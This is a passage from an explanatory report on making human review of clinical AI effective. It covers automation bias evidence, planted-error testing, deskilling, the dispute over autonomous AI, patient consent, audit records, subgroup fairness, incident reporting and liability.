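After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14 and 18 percentage points. The chatbot was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

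These averages mix sound advice with flawed advice. Suppose the doctors in the second group did as well as the others on the three cases where the advice was sound. Their average of 76.1% then implies that they named the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the flawed cases:

(2 × 76.1) − 90.5 = 61.7

Bad advice therefore lowered their scores by nearly 30 points on the cases it affected. They still got most of those cases right, partly because some had not consulted the chatbot.

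The trial compared bad AI advice with good AI advice and had no group without AI, so it can't show that the doctors would have done better without the chatbot. It also can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did compare decisions made with and without AI. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy below the unaided level. Non-specialists and junior trainees were more likely to agree with wrong output.

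Radiologists faced this problem before language models arrived. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews studies, including a mammography experiment, in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. He cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or limited designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is in ordinary practice.

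### Where clinicians did better

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports much less harm in a randomised crossover trial of AI for lung pathology. Pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer and lost accuracy as a result in 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. That percentage is low largely because the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, so a fairer figure is 12 in 120, or one in ten. This is still far better than the doctors did with message drafts. Pathologists can check the AI's answer against the tissue in front of them.

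Something similar may help clinicians who check notes of their own consultations, since they remember what the patient said. *For the record*, a review of AI that writes notes from speech, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

Clinicians can also trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, but seeing its results did not improve their performance on average. The researchers attributed this to automation neglect, meaning the radiologists gave the AI's output less weight than it deserved. A protocol that only tells staff to be suspicious of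 AI could therefore do harm.

It can be hard to tell whether doctors are using their own judgment about an AI's output or neglecting to read it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics where doctors with AI help wrote notes that were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors without it. The researchers took this as evidence that the doctors were not copying the AI, but the result would have been the same if the doctors had never read its output.

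### Why errors get past a qualified reader

Reviewers see few errors, and even fewer as the AI improves, which may make them less vigilant. If one draft in 50 contains a harmful error, a nurse who reads 60 a day sees about one error a day. If the rate falls to one in 500, she sees about one every eight working days and approves hundreds of good drafts in between. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts they read were sound.

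Time pressure adds to the problem. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarises the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price's argument that rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, particularly where funding is short. Dartmouth researchers who studied an online patient portal found that errors and superfluous details in AI drafts can leave doctors with more editing, according to *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (Dartmouth, 2026). Doctors who check drafts properly may therefore save no time, which gives them an incentive to finish sooner by approving each draft at a glance.

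Fluent text removes a warning sign people rely on. A tired colleague's bad note often has gaps and contradictions, but a language model writes a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. The reply about the sick child may well have been accurate about stomach viruses, but the child did not have one. A doctor could see that only by going back to the parent's message and thinking about the symptoms afresh.

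Checking an AI's output is harder when the source data are missing or slow to find. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an algorithm more as its output gets harder to verify. In the invented clinic, the nurse has the patient's medicines and allergies beside the draft. If she had to open three other screens to find them, she would probably open them for the first few drafts of the day and then stop.

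Some reviewers also have little real power to reject AI output. Suppose a hospital's software lets a doctor accept a sepsis alert with one click but makes her type a justification to dismiss it. If she accepts a false alert, the patient gets antibiotics he didn't need but nobody asks her why, whereas dismissing a true one leaves a record with her name on it. She will learn to accept alerts even when she thinks they are wrong. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that constraints on clinicians prevent them from properly questioning AI output, and that human review therefore works mostly as "symbolic reassurance". They add that a lone reviewer can't easily notice harm to particular groups of patients, because that harm tends to show only across many cases.

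### Four conditions for effective review

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out four conditions for effective human judgment in a commentary for *npj Digital Medicine*, which Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises. Here they are applied to the nurse who reviews draft replies:

| Condition | In the clinic | A sign that it is missing |
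|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | She knows that the tool tends to leave out allergies | She can't name a mistake it commonly makes |
| Time to assess the output | Her shift allows several minutes a draft | Most approvals take under 20 seconds |
| Authority to challenge it | She may discard a draft without asking anyone | She has to explain rejections but not approvals |
| Practical ability to intervene | The message waits until she releases it | The system sends drafts after an hour if nobody has acted |

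Hospitals often give staff the authority to overrule an AI system without the ability to intervene. A nurse may be allowed to overrule an insulin pump but learn of a dose only after the pump has delivered it. In the commentary, the conditions apply from procurement until the hospital retires the system. Starting at procurement matters because a hospital that has not yet signed the contract can more easily demand a screen that shows the source data.

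The four conditions are based on argument, and the trial in Pakistan suggests that they are not enough by themselves. Its doctors had 20 hours of training, more than 12 minutes for each case, and freedom to ignore the chatbot, but bad advice still misled them. Hospitals should meet the conditions and then measure whether the review works.

### Remedies, from judging first to planted errors

One popular remedy is to have clinicians form their own judgment before they see the AI's. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Sánchez's account of good reliance on AI centers on this habit, but he presents it as a conceptual framework, without evidence that it improves patients' outcomes. In the most relevant trial, Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both arrangements improved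 diagnosis compared with conventional resources, which is better evidence for using AI in either order than for having clinicians judge first.

Judging first also takes time, but a protocol can require less than a full judgment. In the invented clinic, the screen could show only the patient's message until the nurse had marked it "urgent" or "can wait", and then reveal the draft. This would take a few seconds and make her consider the sick child's symptoms before she read a reassuring answer about stomach viruses. A clinic should test the step locally before relying on it, but trying it would take little effort.

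Researchers have better evidence for telling clinicians which outputs to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, describes a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. They worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy score. That score was based on ratings from three language models from different families.

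Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or barely noticeable. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because a general warning doesn't help a doctor decide which of six recommendations to distrust.

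Explanations from the AI itself have worked less well. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made doctors agree more often with the displayed diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased answers greatly reduced the benefit doctors got from a model, and that showing more of the model's reasoning did not restore it.

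A link to the source is more useful than an explanation because the reviewer can check the summary against it. If a summary gives a potassium level, a click should open the laboratory result. An explanation comes from the same model and may be fluent and wrong in the same way. Links can't show what the summary left out, so the screen also needs a separate list of recent abnormal results and current drugs, taken from the record without passing through the language model.

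Hospitals can also plant test errors in the reviewer's queue, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. This makes errors less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert, and it lets the hospital measure what share of errors they catch, which is hard to learn any other way. The argument for measurement is stronger than the one for alertness, which is mostly an analogy with airport screening. The patient-message simulation was in effect a test of this kind, and it revealed a failure that the doctors' own opinions of the tool would not have shown.

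A clinic that tries this must make sure no planted error can reach a patient. The software should intercept the draft when the nurse presses "send" and tell her at once what she missed. The planted errors should resemble real ones and include omissions, since a test made only of misspelled drug names would measure only proofreading. The clinic also needs to plant enough errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If its nurses catch 24 of 40, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%. Results for a single nurse will be much less certain, so they make a poor basis for ranking staff.

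The evidence on time pressure directly supports limiting workload, though it's hard to say where the limit should be. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing. If her clinic schedules only 20 minutes, she has one minute per note and will have to skim. A clinic can set a sensible cap by timing careful reviews, then dividing the time available by the average time per note. The doctors in Pakistan had plenty of time, so more time alone won't solve the problem.

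### Using a second AI to check the first

Using a second model to check the first could reduce the demand on limited human attention. The traffic-light trial, in which three other models rated ChatGPT's recommendations, offers some support for this. But the researchers had deliberately put errors into those recommendations, and a second model might easily detect a mistake that no model would normally make. Real errors may be harder to detect, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes. If all three raters had learned the same outdated information about a drug, a wrong recommendation would get a green light, and the doctor would have more reason to trust it than if there had been no light.

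In its draft policy positions, AMIA objects to having only a second AI review an AI's explanations and documentation. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen want hospitals to build oversight into the technical environment as well as the clinical and organisational one, rather than rely on individual vigilance. These positions are compatible if the second model directs a person's attention and the person makes the decision, as in the trial, but they conflict if the model clears outputs by itself, as the scoring tool does in the invented clinic.

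A hospital that adds a second model to check the first should choose one from a different developer and test it on errors the first model has actually made. It should also monitor how reviewers handle outputs the checker marks green, meaning it found no error. Reviewers will probably read those less carefully, so if the checker misses an error, it may lower the chance that anyone else finds it.

### Whether unaided skill fades

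A reviewer who rarely works without AI may gradually lose the ability to judge its output. Sánchez reviews the best-known evidence for this deskilling, a 2025 study at several endoscopy centres. Before the centres began using AI routinely, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, their detection rate without AI was 22.4%, about a fifth lower. But the study only compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the fall.

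A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They measured the share of procedures in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
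| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group found more polyps while they used the AI. Their rate was also higher afterwards, at 36.3%, but the patients in that phase were older and more often had symptoms. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the rate was practically unchanged from the first phase, so these doctors showed no measurable lasting improvement from using the AI. The experienced doctors showed no gain and no clear decline.

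The trial does not rule out a decline. For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the change after AI was removed includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in the 2025 study. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The two studies also used different measures, since the Norwegian one excludes small adenomas. Every endoscopist in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so it offers little guidance on trainees who have AI from their first day.

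Given this uncertainty, regular practice without AI is a reasonable precaution where clinicians will need the skill. An endoscopy unit could switch the software off for one list a week and record the results. The unit would have to pool results across doctors, because reliably identifying a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22% takes roughly 800 colonoscopies before and 800 after, more than most doctors do in a year. Detection may be slightly lower on those lists, particularly if a less experienced doctor is working. That reduction is easier to justify in colonoscopy, where the guideline panels disagree about whether the software benefits patients, than in a task where AI clearly prevents harm.

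Practice without the AI also keeps a service's fallback plan realistic. When too many messages are waiting, the invented clinic plans to switch off its drafting tool and have the duty doctor answer them. If he hasn't written a reply himself for two years, he will be slow when the clinic most needs quick replies.

### AI alone or doctor with AI: the 2026 dispute

All these remedies rely on the assumption that a person improves the result. In August 2026, four writers argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that this will soon be false for much of medicine. Advisory Board (2026) identifies them as Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow; Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist; and Neal Khosla, who runs Curai Health. Both Khoslas have business interests that readers may want to consider, though these don't make the argument wrong.

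*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* covers five cognitive tasks: gathering information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. The article says that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at these tasks, and that the gap will widen as AI improves and doctors lose skill by relying on it. It also argues that once AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, a doctor who corrects the AI will tend to make the results worse. The article predicts that such AI will be ready for some real-world tasks, perhaps many, by 2030.

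Arithmetic shows how this seemingly paradoxical argument could be true. Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 AI answers, corrects 30% of the wrong ones and mistakenly changes 2% of the right ones.

| | AI wrong in 80 of 1,000 | AI wrong in 20 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers she corrects | 24 | 6 |
| Right answers she spoils | 18 | 20 |
| Effect of the review | 6 fewer errors | 14 more errors |

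The doctor is equally skilled in both columns. With the better AI, she has fewer errors to find and slightly more correct answers that she might wrongly change. Even if she caught all 20 errors, she would introduce as many as she fixed. However, the table counts all errors equally. If most of her mistaken changes only add an unnecessary blood test, and one of her corrections saves a child with ketoacidosis, her review is worth having in both columns.

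John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, rejected the proposal. "Physicians have to be in the loop," he told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026), and he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. He also argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. The two sides are partly discussing different things, since the *JAMA* article is about cognitive work and a patient with chest pain needs someone to examine him and perhaps open a blocked artery. Whyte's point about what patients want also concerns values, which a trial of diagnostic accuracy can't settle.

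The trials give the *JAMA* writers some support. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned doctors to use either GPT-4 with the usual reference sources or those sources alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that there were 50 doctors, 24 of them still in training, and that each had an hour for up to six written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez, so the doctors gained almost nothing from a tool that outscored them.

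Doctors working with AI did better in later trials. *AI Consilium* describes a second trial by Goh's group, on managing patients, in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. Everett and colleagues also found that AI helped doctors. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat AI alone in either trial. These two trials suggest only that a doctor adds little to AI's score on such tests, not that she lowers it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a more lifelike test, in which the AI made suggestions while the doctor talked to a simulated patient. The paper concludes that the value of such tools may depend on how their output fits into the doctor's reasoning as well as on the model's ability.

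Good scores on written cases also don't show that an AI would provide good care, because whoever writes a case has already decided which facts matter, and gathering those facts is the first of the five tasks in the *JAMA* article. BMJ Future Health's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can outperform people with AI on complex reasoning, but adds that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of practice. In the trials with planted errors, half of the recommendations were wrong, so AI alone would have done badly, and doctors still got many of the cases right. Those trials measure how much doctors contribute when the AI fails, whereas in Goh's trials it mostly succeeds. A hospital needs to know how often its own AI fails before it can tell which trials are more relevant.

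Rajpurkar proposes dividing cases between AI and clinicians to reduce overlapping work. AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they were unsure. His team found that AI helped most when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. This is a form of selective review, so clinicians would still not review cases where the AI is confident but wrong.

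For now, payment and liability rules in the United States largely assume that a clinician is involved, as epocrates notes in its summary of the *JAMA* article. Hospitals will therefore keep most of their reviewers whichever side is right, and can meanwhile collect the data to settle the question for themselves. Most already log what reviewers change. A second clinician who doesn't know which version came from the AI could judge a sample of those changes, and the hospital would learn how many corrected an error and how many introduced one.

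## Consent, records, training, fairness and responsibility

Even if a nurse checks AI drafts carefully, a clinic can still treat its patients badly. Patients may not know that software writes the replies, or the software may work poorly for people whose first language isn't English. If a reply causes harm, the clinic may be unable to find out which version of the tool wrote it. A protocol needs clauses for these problems as well as for supervision, and managers need a way to tell when a clause isn't working. Most of the sample clauses below are for the invented clinic whose AI drafts 1,000 replies a week to patients' messages.

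### When to tell patients and when to ask them

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care makes clinicians responsible for making sure patients know that AI is part of their care, why it is used, and what its benefits and risks are. It normally leaves each organisation to decide how to tell patients and what kind of consent to seek, in proportion to the risk. But it says patients must explicitly consent if a tool shares their information with a third party or reuses it, for example to train a model.

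The AMA's governance toolkit, written with the consultancy Manatt Health, is less demanding. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*, the toolkit requires an AI policy to include transparency guidelines, but on consent it advises health systems to check whether their existing policies need changing. A hospital could follow that advice and conclude that it never has to ask a patient's permission.

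In *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, Yu (2026) argues that patients should be told which decisions the AI can influence, not merely that "AI is used". Where it is legally and clinically feasible, they should be able to decline AI and still get reasonable care. They should also be able to question an AI-based recommendation and have a person review it.

Experts also disagree over whether AI may itself obtain consent. Medical Protection, which defends and indemnifies doctors, publishes an AI Safer Practice Framework in two parts, INFORMED for ethical decisions about using AI and RECORDS for documenting them. Its adviser Rattan (2025) writes in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* that clinicians cannot delegate gaining consent to algorithms. Allen and colleagues would let a hospital try Consent-GPT, the chatbot that explains operations to patients, if a research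 ethics committee approved. A hospital could satisfy both positions by letting the chatbot explain the operation and having the surgeon confirm that the patient understands and agrees.

A workable rule is to ask patients for consent to the AI itself when it changes who hears the consultation, who holds the data, or whether a person looks at the case at all. For other uses, telling the patient is usually enough.

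| Use | Tell or ask | If the patient refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Software moves suspicious chest X-rays up the worklist, and a radiologist reads every film | Tell, in a general notice | The film keeps its ordinary place |
| AI drafts a reply and a nurse reads it first | Tell, in the reply | A nurse writes the reply |
| AI sends a reply that nobody has read | Ask, when the patient signs up | A nurse writes the reply |
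| A scribe records the consultation | Ask, at the start of the visit | The doctor types the notes |
| Software clears eye photographs with no human reader | Ask, before taking the photograph | An eye professional reads it |
| A vendor trains its model on the patient's data | Ask, separately from consent to care | Care goes ahead unchanged |

Only the last row comes directly from the Commission. The others are judgments. The first is debatable because a patient who opts out of the worklist software may wait longer with a collapsed lung, so a hospital could reasonably decide not to offer an opt-out.

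For the invented clinic, under selective review, the clause might read:

The sign-up page for messages states that AI drafts the replies, that a nurse reads only some of them before they go out, and that patients can have a nurse write theirs instead. The clinic sends AI-drafted replies only to patients who have agreed. They can change their minds at any time, online, by phone or at the front desk. Nurse-written replies meet the same one-day deadline. Any patient may ask a nurse or doctor to look again at a reply, without giving a reason.

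If the clinic wrote that nurses review AI drafts and left out "only some of them", it would mislead the patients whose replies are among the 700 a week that nobody reads.

If no patient has chosen a nurse in several months, the most likely explanation is that nobody noticed the offer. The clinic should also compare waiting times. Refusing AI puts patients at a disadvantage if they wait three days for a reply while everyone else waits one.

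No single consent procedure will suit every patient. Explaining the AI to someone who is bleeding heavily could delay treatment, and an unconscious patient or a small child can't consent. Relatives may also disagree with one another or with the clinicians. Yu raises these problems but doesn't settle who should decide. A hospital can apply its existing rules for consent to treatment, including who speaks for a patient who can't, and tell the patient about the AI afterwards.

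### Records that let someone reconstruct the decision

Suppose a family complains in March that the clinic's October reply left out the patient's allergy, and the vendor has updated the AI tool twice since. If the clinic kept only the final text, it can't tell whether the AI omitted the allergy or the nurse deleted it.

The Commission asks clinicians to label records that AI helped to create and to note what they did about alerts. Medical Protection's RECORDS has a similar purpose, which is to document AI-assisted decisions and the clinical reasons for them. But a label doesn't reveal what the AI had to work with. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports a case that worries the AMA, in which an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis and the physician can't verify the inputs. The record therefore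 has to include them:

> For each draft, the system automatically saves the tool's name and version, the time, a list of the record entries it used, and the original wording. It also saves the final reply, the name of the nurse who reviewed it or the words "not reviewed", and the reason for any override. The clinic keeps this information for as long as it keeps the patient's record.

The nurse enters only the reason, because she would soon stop filling in a form that also asked for the version number. The retention period is longer than the EU's six-month minimum for logs because patients may bring negligence claims years after an error.

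Deciding how long to keep audio from AI scribes is harder. The Commission tells clinicians to take reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify personal information they no longer need. But once the recording is gone, nobody can check whether the scribe left something out of the note. One compromise is to keep the recording for a few weeks after the clinician signs the note, so that the patient has time to read it and object.

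A manager can test the clause twice a year by picking ten old replies and trying to work out what the nurse saw and why she acted as she did. It is a bad sign if the manager can't, or if most of the listed override reasons are "other".

### Training, and a test that a careless reviewer would fail

The AMA toolkit calls for training for everyone in the organisation who uses AI. AMA's *Boost health AI training across medical education continuum* reports that the association's delegates have also voted to support model learning objectives and teaching materials. Medical students and trainees want such courses to cover ethics, bias, evaluation and safe use at work. These are sensible subjects, but a general course can't teach a nurse what one particular tool tends to get wrong. In the trial in Pakistan, 20 hours of training didn't stop bad advice from misleading doctors. The clinic should therefore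 ask its nurses to demonstrate the skill:

> Before reviewing live drafts, each nurse attends a session on this tool's known errors and then reviews 30 test drafts. Six contain a serious error, and in at least two of the six the error is an omission. She must correct all six. A nurse who misses any goes through them with a trainer and may retake the test once, with new drafts. Nurses repeat the test every year and after any update that changes what the tool does. Agency nurses take the same test.

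The test includes omissions because the Commission distinguishes two errors that come from relying too much on AI: acting on a wrong recommendation, and failing to act when the AI has missed something.

The number of planted errors matters more than the number of drafts. If every error is equally hard to spot, a nurse who catches 60% of them will correct all six only 5% of the time:

0.6⁶ = 0.047

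The weaker nurse has about a 9% chance of passing with the retake. A nurse who catches 95% of serious errors has a 74% chance of passing at the first attempt and a 93% chance with the retake. If the test had only two serious errors, the weaker nurse would have a 59% chance of passing with a retake, so the clinic would learn little from the test.

A nurse who passes has shown that she can recognise a serious error when she is looking for one, but she may still miss one at the end of a long day. If every nurse has passed but nurses keep missing test errors planted in the live queue, the clinic should look at workload and the review screen before ordering more training.

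### Patient data and unapproved tools

KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) cites surveys suggesting that roughly half of American physicians use OpenEvidence, a free AI tool for clinical questions. A hospital therefore can't assume that its staff use only the tools it bought.

The AMA toolkit accepts some use of public tools. According to Fierce Healthcare, it wants a policy to list permitted uses, such as drafting marketing material or summarising research, and to forbid staff to enter patients' health information into publicly available tools. The Australian rule, which limits clinicians to authorised tools, is stricter. It is also easier to state, but a hospital that bans public tools without providing a good alternative may only move their use to personal phones. The clinic could write:

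> Staff enter information about patients only into tools on the clinic's approved list, even if the patient's name has been removed. Staff may ask other tools general questions that would read the same for any patient. Anyone who has entered patient information elsewhere tells the privacy lead the same day. The clinic does not discipline staff for a first report made in good faith.

The question "What is the usual dose of gentamicin?" passes this test, but one about a 43-year-old firefighter with a rare liver disease fails because people who know him could recognise him from the description.

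Approved tools need checking too. The AMA's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) tells physicians to require the developer's data security and privacy policies. Australian clinicians should confirm that the tool stores and processes personal information in Australia. The law allows the information to go abroad if standards there are equivalent, but the Commission considers it mostly impractical for a clinician to judge whether they are.

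A year without reports probably means that staff are keeping quiet. The hospital's network records are a better indication. If traffic to public chatbots rises while use of the approved tool falls, staff find it inadequate, and the hospital should ask them why.

### When a good average hides a badly served group

Suppose 100 of the clinic's 1,000 weekly messages come from patients with limited English. The clinic uses selective review, so nurses read the 300 drafts that the scoring tool ranks as riskiest and catch 80% of the harmful errors in them.

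| | Fluent English | Limited English | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a week | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Drafts with a harmful error | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Of these, drafts the nurses read | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Harmful errors that reach patients | 2.2 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| The same, per 1,000 drafts | 2.4 | 50 | 7.2 |

The overall figure of 7.2 made selective review look better than having nurses read every draft. But patients with limited English receive harmful errors at about 20 times the rate of other patients. The AI makes more mistakes in replies to these patients, and the scoring tool then leaves four of their nine faulty drafts out of the nurses' queue. A clinic that tested only the drafting tool would find the higher error rate but not the faulty drafts that the scoring tool leaves out.

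The clinic could have a nurse read all 100 of these drafts. At the same catch rate, the errors reaching this group would fall from 5.0 to 1.8 a week, and the total from 7.2 to 4.0. Nurses would read at most 100 more drafts, which would take about 11 hours at nearly seven minutes each. The clinic could also stop using AI for these patients, but they might then wait longer for replies, which would be unfair in another way.

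An ordinary audit would probably miss the problem. A random sample of 50 of the 1,000 drafts would include about five from the group with limited English, and there is a 62% chance that none of those five would contain a harmful error. If the auditor drew 50 drafts from each group, she would almost certainly find at least one harmful error in the limited-English group. The estimated error rate would still be rough, because nine errors in 100 drafts are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 16%.

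Vendors may have no figures for subgroups. The AMA's evaluation guide treats a claim of "no notable biases" without such data as a warning sign. It also shows that the groups that matter aren't always demographic. A dermatologist should ask whether a skin cancer tool works on the scalp and hands, and a family doctor whether a risk score built on older adults with several chronic illnesses suits children. No clinic can test every group, so clinics can start with those for whom there is a specific reason to expect failure, such as groups defined by language for a text generator or by skin tone for a tool that reads photographs.

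> Every three months, the audit lead reports the number of drafts checked and the harmful errors per 1,000 replies for each listed group. If a group's rate is more than twice the overall rate, a nurse reads every draft for that group until the audit lead has found and fixed the cause. If the sample is too small to tell whether rates differ, the audit lead checks more drafts and does not report "no difference".

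The threshold of twice the overall rate is arbitrary, but setting it in advance stops managers from deciding afterwards that the gap they found is acceptable.

Fairness can also be a legal duty. In a November 2024 document, the AMA explained that a US federal rule against discrimination in health care requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, including AI. The AMA had opposed the proposed version of the rule because of the liability it would create. A clinic that produced this table and acted on it would have good evidence that it had made such efforts.

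### Reporting incidents and working without the AI

If a new version of the drafting tool drops allergies from its replies, the same fault may be in hundreds of messages before anyone notices. An incident clause for AI therefore has to start a search for other patients:

> Anyone who finds an AI error that harmed a patient, or could have if nobody had caught it, reports it immediately and ticks "AI involved". If the reply has already gone out, the duty doctor contacts the patient at once. Within one working day, the safety lead searches the saved drafts for the same error in other replies and informs the vendor.

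The clause covers near misses because an error that one nurse corrects in a draft may get past another. It should also list the outside bodies to notify. In Australia, the Commission names the device regulator for adverse events, the privacy regulator for data breaches and the health complaints authority for actual or potential harm. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a hospital that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider and the authorities.

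Managers can compare the reports with the override records. If nurses corrected 40 drafts last month for medical reasons and nobody filed a report, some near misses have probably gone unreported.

The AI can also stop working. The AMA's evaluation guide warns against vendors who are vague about this, and says that obstetric teams should know how a tool that supports fetal monitoring will handle a failure during an emergency. Staff notice when a drafting tool crashes because there are no drafts, but it is much harder to notice that software for finding collapsed lungs has stopped, because they would also see no flags if no patient had one.

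The software's usual flag rate offers a simple check. At the accuracy and disease rate worked out earlier for ordinary practice, it would flag about 473 of every 10,000 chest X-rays. A hospital that takes 100 a day would expect about five flags, and a day with none would occur by chance only about once in four months. Its protocol could use that fact:

> If the software has raised no flag for 24 hours, the senior radiographer runs a stored film that it should flag. If the software does not flag the film, she tells the radiologists, who then read emergency chest films first until the software works again.

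A hospital that takes ten chest X-rays a day would need a longer interval, because most days would pass without a flag. When a radiologist is ready to read every film promptly, either hospital can test the clause by switching off the software without warning the staff and timing how long they take to notice.

### A signature without control

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors. Human accountability is a main theme of its report on AI, FSMB (2024). JD Supra quotes the FSMB's position that the physician is ultimately responsible for using AI and "should be held accountable for any harms that occur". The FSMB adds that how far a board should hold a physician accountable depends on the context. It places administrative tasks at the low end of the risk scale and clinical decision support at the high end.

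Requiring a clinician to sign off AI output gives patients a named person who answers for their care, and the risk of losing a licence gives the clinician a reason to read the output carefully. But the requirement doesn't give the clinician more time or a better screen. Rattan warns that treating clinicians as the ultimate safeguard risks overestimating human reliability. This is a notable admission from an organisation whose own framework relies on clinicians to sign off AI output.

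Blaming the clinic's nurses for the errors they miss won't make them catch many more. The vendor could make the tool more accurate and the clinic could give the nurses more time, but both have less reason to if the nurses take the blame.

Contracts can have the same effect. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

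The AMA has proposed a different division in a series of texts since October 2026. Its framework for AI agents, which Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, summarises, assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent harm. Applied to one harmful reply that ignores an allergy, that principle gives different answers depending on the cause:

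| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| An update made the tool drop allergies, and the vendor told nobody | The developer |
| The clinic connected the tool to an old medication list | The clinic |
| The clinic allowed the nurse 20 seconds a draft | The clinic |
| The nurse had enough time, saw the allergy on the screen and approved the draft | The nurse |

These answers broadly match the duties Cognizant lists. Developers are responsible for safe design, representative training data, validation, documentation and monitoring. Hospitals must choose tools carefully, test them locally, monitor their performance and train staff. Clinicians make the final decision about the patient. In the EU, companies that embed AI in medical devices can also be liable as manufacturers under the Product Liability Directive.

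At the end of October, the AMA published a liability framework. It divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and it targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Under such a clause, one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's losses, so a hospital could have to pay for a fault in the vendor's product.

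The AMA's House of Delegates then adopted a policy on 9 November. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA will seek laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its recommendation. The AMA says the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants protection for physicians who use AI products as intended, compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, and disclosure of product limitations and performance data. The AMA also wants hospitals, insurers and technology vendors to be responsible when they require the use of a product that causes a harmful error.

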